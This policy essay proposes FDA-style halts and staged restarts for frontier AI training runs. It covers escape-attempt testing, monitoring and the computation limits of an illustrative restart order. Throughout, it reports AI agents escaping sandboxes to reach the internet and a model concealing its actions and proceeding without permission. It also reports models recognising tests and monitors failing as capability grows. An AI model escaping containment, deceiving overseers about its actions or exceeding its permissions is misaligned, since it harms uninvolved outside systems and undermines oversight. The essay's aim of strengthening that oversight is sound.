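A stage that uses 1% of the planned computation costs roughly 1% as much as the full run, and the developer can test the resulting model thousands of times. Drug trials can't produce evidence so cheaply. If no one is injured in a trial of 300 patients, the risk of injury could still be as high as about 1%. If a model makes no escape attempts in 300,000 simulated tasks, the risk could be at most about 1 in 100,000 per task, assuming that the simulated tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

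An outsider can also check a limit on computation. A developer can record how many chips it used and for how long, and an inspector can compare those records with the electricity bill. A promise to use only "lower-risk" environments is harder to check, because the inspector and the developer have to agree on which ones are risky.

A partial stop is also less disruptive than a full one. While OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. A developer that expects to keep some work going has less reason to hide a problem or delay a stop, but also less reason to fix the problem quickly.

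### Predicting a large run from small ones

Small runs are better at predicting a model's average ability than its behavior in a particular situation. In each of the Llama families, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. A developer could measure this slope in a few small runs and project the capability of a large one, as long as it kept the same training method.

New methods can make such projections too low. Ho and colleagues projected the trend up to September 2024 forward by a year and slightly underestimated the best models, probably because developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. A restart order should therefore require the developer to use the same method at every stage, or to repeat the early stages if it changes the method.

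An overall score can also hide a dangerous strength. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that used images. So after a hacking incident, an overall score would be a poor substitute for tests of hacking.

Some abilities may also appear too suddenly for widely spaced stages to catch. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of OpenAI's safety rules, cited research in which models fully acquired in-context learning over a fivefold increase in computation. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. A dangerous ability that appeared as quickly could develop entirely between 10% and 100% of the planned computation, though this one case doesn't show that any would.

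More frequent tests would reduce this risk. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary of the first version of OpenAI's rules, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective computation doubled. Under the same rule, the last stage of a restart would include extra tests at 20%, 40% and 80% of the planned computation.

Good behavior is harder to predict than ability. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on why OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI found these problems before release, which suggests its tests were useful. But the older model's results would not have predicted them, so a developer has to repeat its behavioral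 tests at every stage, even if the model passed them all at the previous one.

None of this evidence tests whether small RL runs can predict escape attempts in a large one. A developer could start to test this by writing down its predictions before each stage and publishing how accurate they were.

### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work, whereas patients can't change a liver test result by knowing they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognize tests and to set thresholds that would block training. These measures would help if the model's written reasoning showed that it had recognized the test. If the model recognized the test without writing that down, the developer might count a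 misleading result as evidence of safety.

OpenAI has also found that its models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A monitor that catches every violation at 1% of the planned computation might therefore miss some at 100%.

Returning to an earlier saved version can remove what a model learned during the halted run, but only if the developer goes back far enough. The model may have started looking for ways around its restrictions long before it found one that worked. The developer needs complete records to find out when this started, and may have to discard weeks of good training along with the bad.

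AI training also differs from drug trials in who is at risk. Participants in a drug trial have agreed to take the drug, and in a trial that enrolls 20 people, it can directly injure no more than 20. People whose computers an AI agent attacks have not consented, and a limit on training computation does not limit how many of them there are. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents.

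Consent is the strongest reason to be stricter with AI restarts than with drug trials. FDA can let patients accept an unexplained risk because they may benefit from the drug and can refuse it. An AI developer can't ask for consent from everyone its agents might reach, so its first condition for restarting training should be containment that would protect them even if the model tried to escape.

### How a fixed limit loses its effect

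A limit on computation also weakens as developers find more efficient ways to train. Suppose an authority limits a developer to one-tenth of the computation it had planned. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the developer can achieve the originally planned result within the limit after ln(10)/ln(*g*) years, the time it takes for efficiency to improve tenfold.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods at each point, their central estimate was ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

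| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a one-tenth limit loses its effect |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 9 times | 1.0 year |
| 50 times | 7 months |

The last row uses the top of the range for the sixfold estimate. At the bottom of that range, a factor of 1, efficiency would not improve and the limit would last indefinitely. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, because they didn't have enough data to check. If large runs gain faster, a limit on them would lose its effect sooner.

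This is a minor problem for a restart that lasts a few weeks, because at a sixfold yearly gain, efficiency improves by about 16% in 30 days. It is a serious problem for a limit that lasts a year or is written into law. An authority could tighten the limit over time, at that rate from 10% of the original plan to about 4% after six months. But it would have to know how fast efficiency is improving, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

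Another solution is to limit capability directly. In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reported that OpenAI would define these levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests.

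Perplexity has the advantage of changing smoothly as a model improves. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. For now, an authority would do better to set a limit on computation with an expiry date and add tests of the specific ability that caused the halt.

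### A safety case as the complete response

A company whose drug trial is on hold has to address every deficiency in FDA's letter. An AI developer could do the same with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

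A complete response addresses the problems the FDA has found, while a safety case has to show that the whole activity is safe enough, so it should also cover dangers the authority missed. The broader scope suits AI training, where the next failure may differ from the last. But a safety case can become long and hard for reviewers to challenge, so it should begin by answering each deficiency the authority listed, with evidence.

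OpenAI's guidelines of September 28 provide a possible outline for a staged restart. They cover RL training but not the later use of a model, and they divide the technical safeguards into training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the company would check the safety case for a training run. A team member who did not write the safety case would write a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk, and the training team would have to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run.

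Under the guidelines, training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a new security flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company should immediately start carrying out its plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a good idea that FDA could borrow, since a drug company's response contains only its own side. The vetoes are weaker than they look because everyone who holds one works for the company. Zvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. An authority that waited for aviation's standard of proof might never allow a restart, but one with a lower standard could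 still refuse a safety case that left a known escape route open.

### An illustrative restart order

Suppose an AI authority with powers like the FDA's has stopped an RL run after agents used a flaw in a logging service to reach an outside website. The run had used 40% of its planned computation, and nobody answered the first alert for three hours. All the numbers in this example are invented, and a real authority would need evidence to set its own. The authority's order might read as follows.

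1. The developer may not continue this run or use any version of the model saved during it. Other runs may continue if they do not depend on the same logging service.
2. The developer must correct three deficiencies. It must close the route through the logging service, make sure that somebody answers alerts, and find out whether training rewarded the agents for trying to escape.
3. The developer's complete response must be a safety case that addresses each deficiency. It must include a dissent report and give the authority access to the original records.
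4. The authority will reply in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete response, and will give its reasons if it continues the halt. If it misses the deadline, the run remains stopped.
5. If the authority agrees to a restart, the developer must begin from the version saved before the run started. It must follow the stages in the table and keep the model off the live internet.
6. After each of the first two stages, the developer must send in its results and wait for written permission. The authority will reply within 10 days, and its silence does not allow the next stage.
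7. The developer must stop the run at once if an agent makes an unauthorized connection, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within 15 minutes, or if anyone finds a flaw that undermines the safety case. Only the authority may permit a restart.

| Stage | Limit on planned RL computation | Most agents running at once | When the developer must test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | At 1% |
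| 2 | 10% | 1,000 | At 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 10,000 | At 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% |

At each test, the developer would give the model 3,000 simulated chances to escape, including a copy of the situation that caused the halt. A single attempt would stop the run, even if the sandbox blocked it. The developer could not count any escape test that the model recognized as a test. The developer would also plant 300 violations in the records of the agents' work, and its monitors would have to catch all of them.

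The rule about attempts is strict because a blocked attempt shows that the model's training has failed, even though the containment worked. If the model tries to escape in 1 task out of 3,000, each round of tests has about a 63% chance of revealing it, but the chance falls to about 10% if it tries in 1 out of 30,000. Even if the tests find no attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, so a final stage with 10 million tasks could include 10,000 escape attempts. The tests can justify moving to the next stage but not restoring internet access.

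If the developer started again from before the run, it would lose 40% of its planned computation. It could ask to restart from a later version if its records showed when the agents first looked for a way out. The authority should be cautious about agreeing, because a search of the records could miss the first attempt, as Anthropic's search missed an incident in 2026.

The order also does not let the developer certify its own repair. FDA removed a similar option from its rules in 1998, and the case for excluding it is stronger in AI training. OpenAI's repairs in summer 2026 did not prevent another model from reaching the internet that September.

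### Whether 30 days suits AI development

Thirty days is longer than some pauses developers have chosen themselves, such as OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, the best models improve by about 0.045 points in 30 days. The ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 points of each other, so a month's delay could set a developer back by nearly a quarter of that range. A leading company might fall behind a competitor that had the same weakness but kept training.

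But developers have also accepted longer delays. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new, more capable model to help build its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quoted Amodei calling the wait a "control rod" for AI development. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day version.

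Anthropic chose the date of its delay and could plan around it, whereas a halt after an incident comes without warning. Its experience still suggests that a 30-day review would not cripple a large company, especially one that could use the idle chips for other work.

A shorter deadline might also produce worse decisions. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, its outside testers still had not verified its repairs. FDA's reviewers can often answer within 30 days because they already have the trial's plan and the drug's history. An AI authority that first saw a training system after an incident would have much more to learn. It could save time by placing evaluators inside the company before any incident, as Amodei has proposed.

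The illustrative order allows 30 days for the first decision and 10 for each of the two later ones, or 50 days of review in total. This is a reasonable compromise because the later reviews cover only new results. The authority should publish how often it meets these deadlines, as FDA does, and how often it allows a restart. If it regularly answered late, lawmakers could give it more staff. If training instead restarted automatically after a missed deadline, people outside the company would bear the risk of the authority's delay.

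### Who could issue such an order

No US agency has power over AI training comparable to FDA's power over drug trials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, and the state can seek fines. The act does not let an official stop a training run and set the terms of its restart. A court could order a company to stop, but someone would first have to sue with a legal claim, and judges would have to work out a restart procedure for each case.

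The EU has somewhat more authority, mostly over models that are already on the market. Its AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. This might force a company to retrain a model it already sells, but it doesn't clearly let the Commission halt the training of a new one. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know a model will pass a set amount of training computation, so the Commission may learn about a large training run before it ends.

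OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties in California and the EU, reflects this focus on released models. Its risk assessments cover OpenAI's externally deployed models, and internal models only in some cases, when the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. The breaches of 2026 happened during training and testing, before the models would normally have been covered by such rules.

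New US legislation could close the gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law, including required risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Under the fifth, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This goes further than an Anthropic proposal to let the federal government block or deter dangerous deployments, described in The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

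Congress is not close to passing such a law. Stanton (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and may try again, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

Until then, developers could create a version of the order by contract. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. Its members could agree to stop a run after a defined incident and restart only with an outside panel's permission. This would be faster than legislation, and because the panel could block a restart, it would have more power than the evaluators who now examine these companies' work. But a member could leave when the agreement became expensive, and companies that never joined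 could keep training.

A new authority would also need to know which runs exist. FDA can stop a trial because the company had to file an application before the trial began. An AI law could require a short notice before any very large run, listing the planned computation, the environments and tools, and the person responsible for stopping it. Training could begin without formal approval, but the authority would already have this information if it had to intervene.

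### The debate over an FDA for AI

Proposals to regulate AI like drugs have mostly concerned approval before a product goes on sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, asked what FDA's methods could offer for overseeing foundation models, large models that other companies build on. Its authors said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* that an approval process gives regulators valuable information before a risk spreads, and that FDA had built its expertise this way. An approval process also makes the developer prove its case, whereas AI regulators often have to find the danger themselves.

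*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's earlier paper *An FDA for AI*, urged governments to seriously consider approval rules for the most advanced models and recommended several steps to prepare before the rules took effect. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argued for such an agency on the grounds that companies had already broken voluntary commitments.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a US policy group, was more cautious and drew lessons from the agency without treating it as a road map. Its chapter *Lessons from the FDA Model* argued that regulators should judge a product's safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policymakers had focused on risk without asking enough about whether the systems work.

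When FDA considers whether a halted trial can restart, it weighs the trial's danger against what patments might gain. In AI training, the developer gets most of the benefit, while outsiders bear much of the risk. The authority deciding on a restart should therefore ask what the training run is for and whether a smaller or less capable model would do. The answer may be hard to judge, since companies often train general models before they know all the models' uses. But a developer that can't explain why it needs the full run has a weak case for imposing the extra risk.

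A power to halt training would be more modest than a power to approve it. Most runs could begin without permission, and the authority would need to state a reason for stopping one. This would avoid much of the delay that critics associate with FDA, but the authority might not act until a model had caused harm. Requiring approval would be safer for a run that could do irreversible damage the first time its containment failed.

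Governments would also have to decide who does the technical work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assessed a framework proposed by an AI developer that relied on a new industry of private assessors. The paper suggested that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading companies to examine. The case for a government team is especially strong for restart decisions, because a private assessor hoping for more work from a company would be under pressure to let that company resume training.

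Amodei's proposals have drawn criticism from opposite sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that they had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Trump has argued that strict rules could slow US progress and that China might catch up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that some safety experts thought the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

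Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. That argument is much weaker against a temporary halt of one run after a specific failure. A delay of a month or two would shrink the US lead only slightly, and a model that attacks outside systems during training also endangers the country that built it. Supporters of a ban have a stronger objection, which is that staged restarts assume a developer can eventually show that the full run is safe enough. If the developer can't, the authority must be willing to keep the run stopped, however well the first two stages went.
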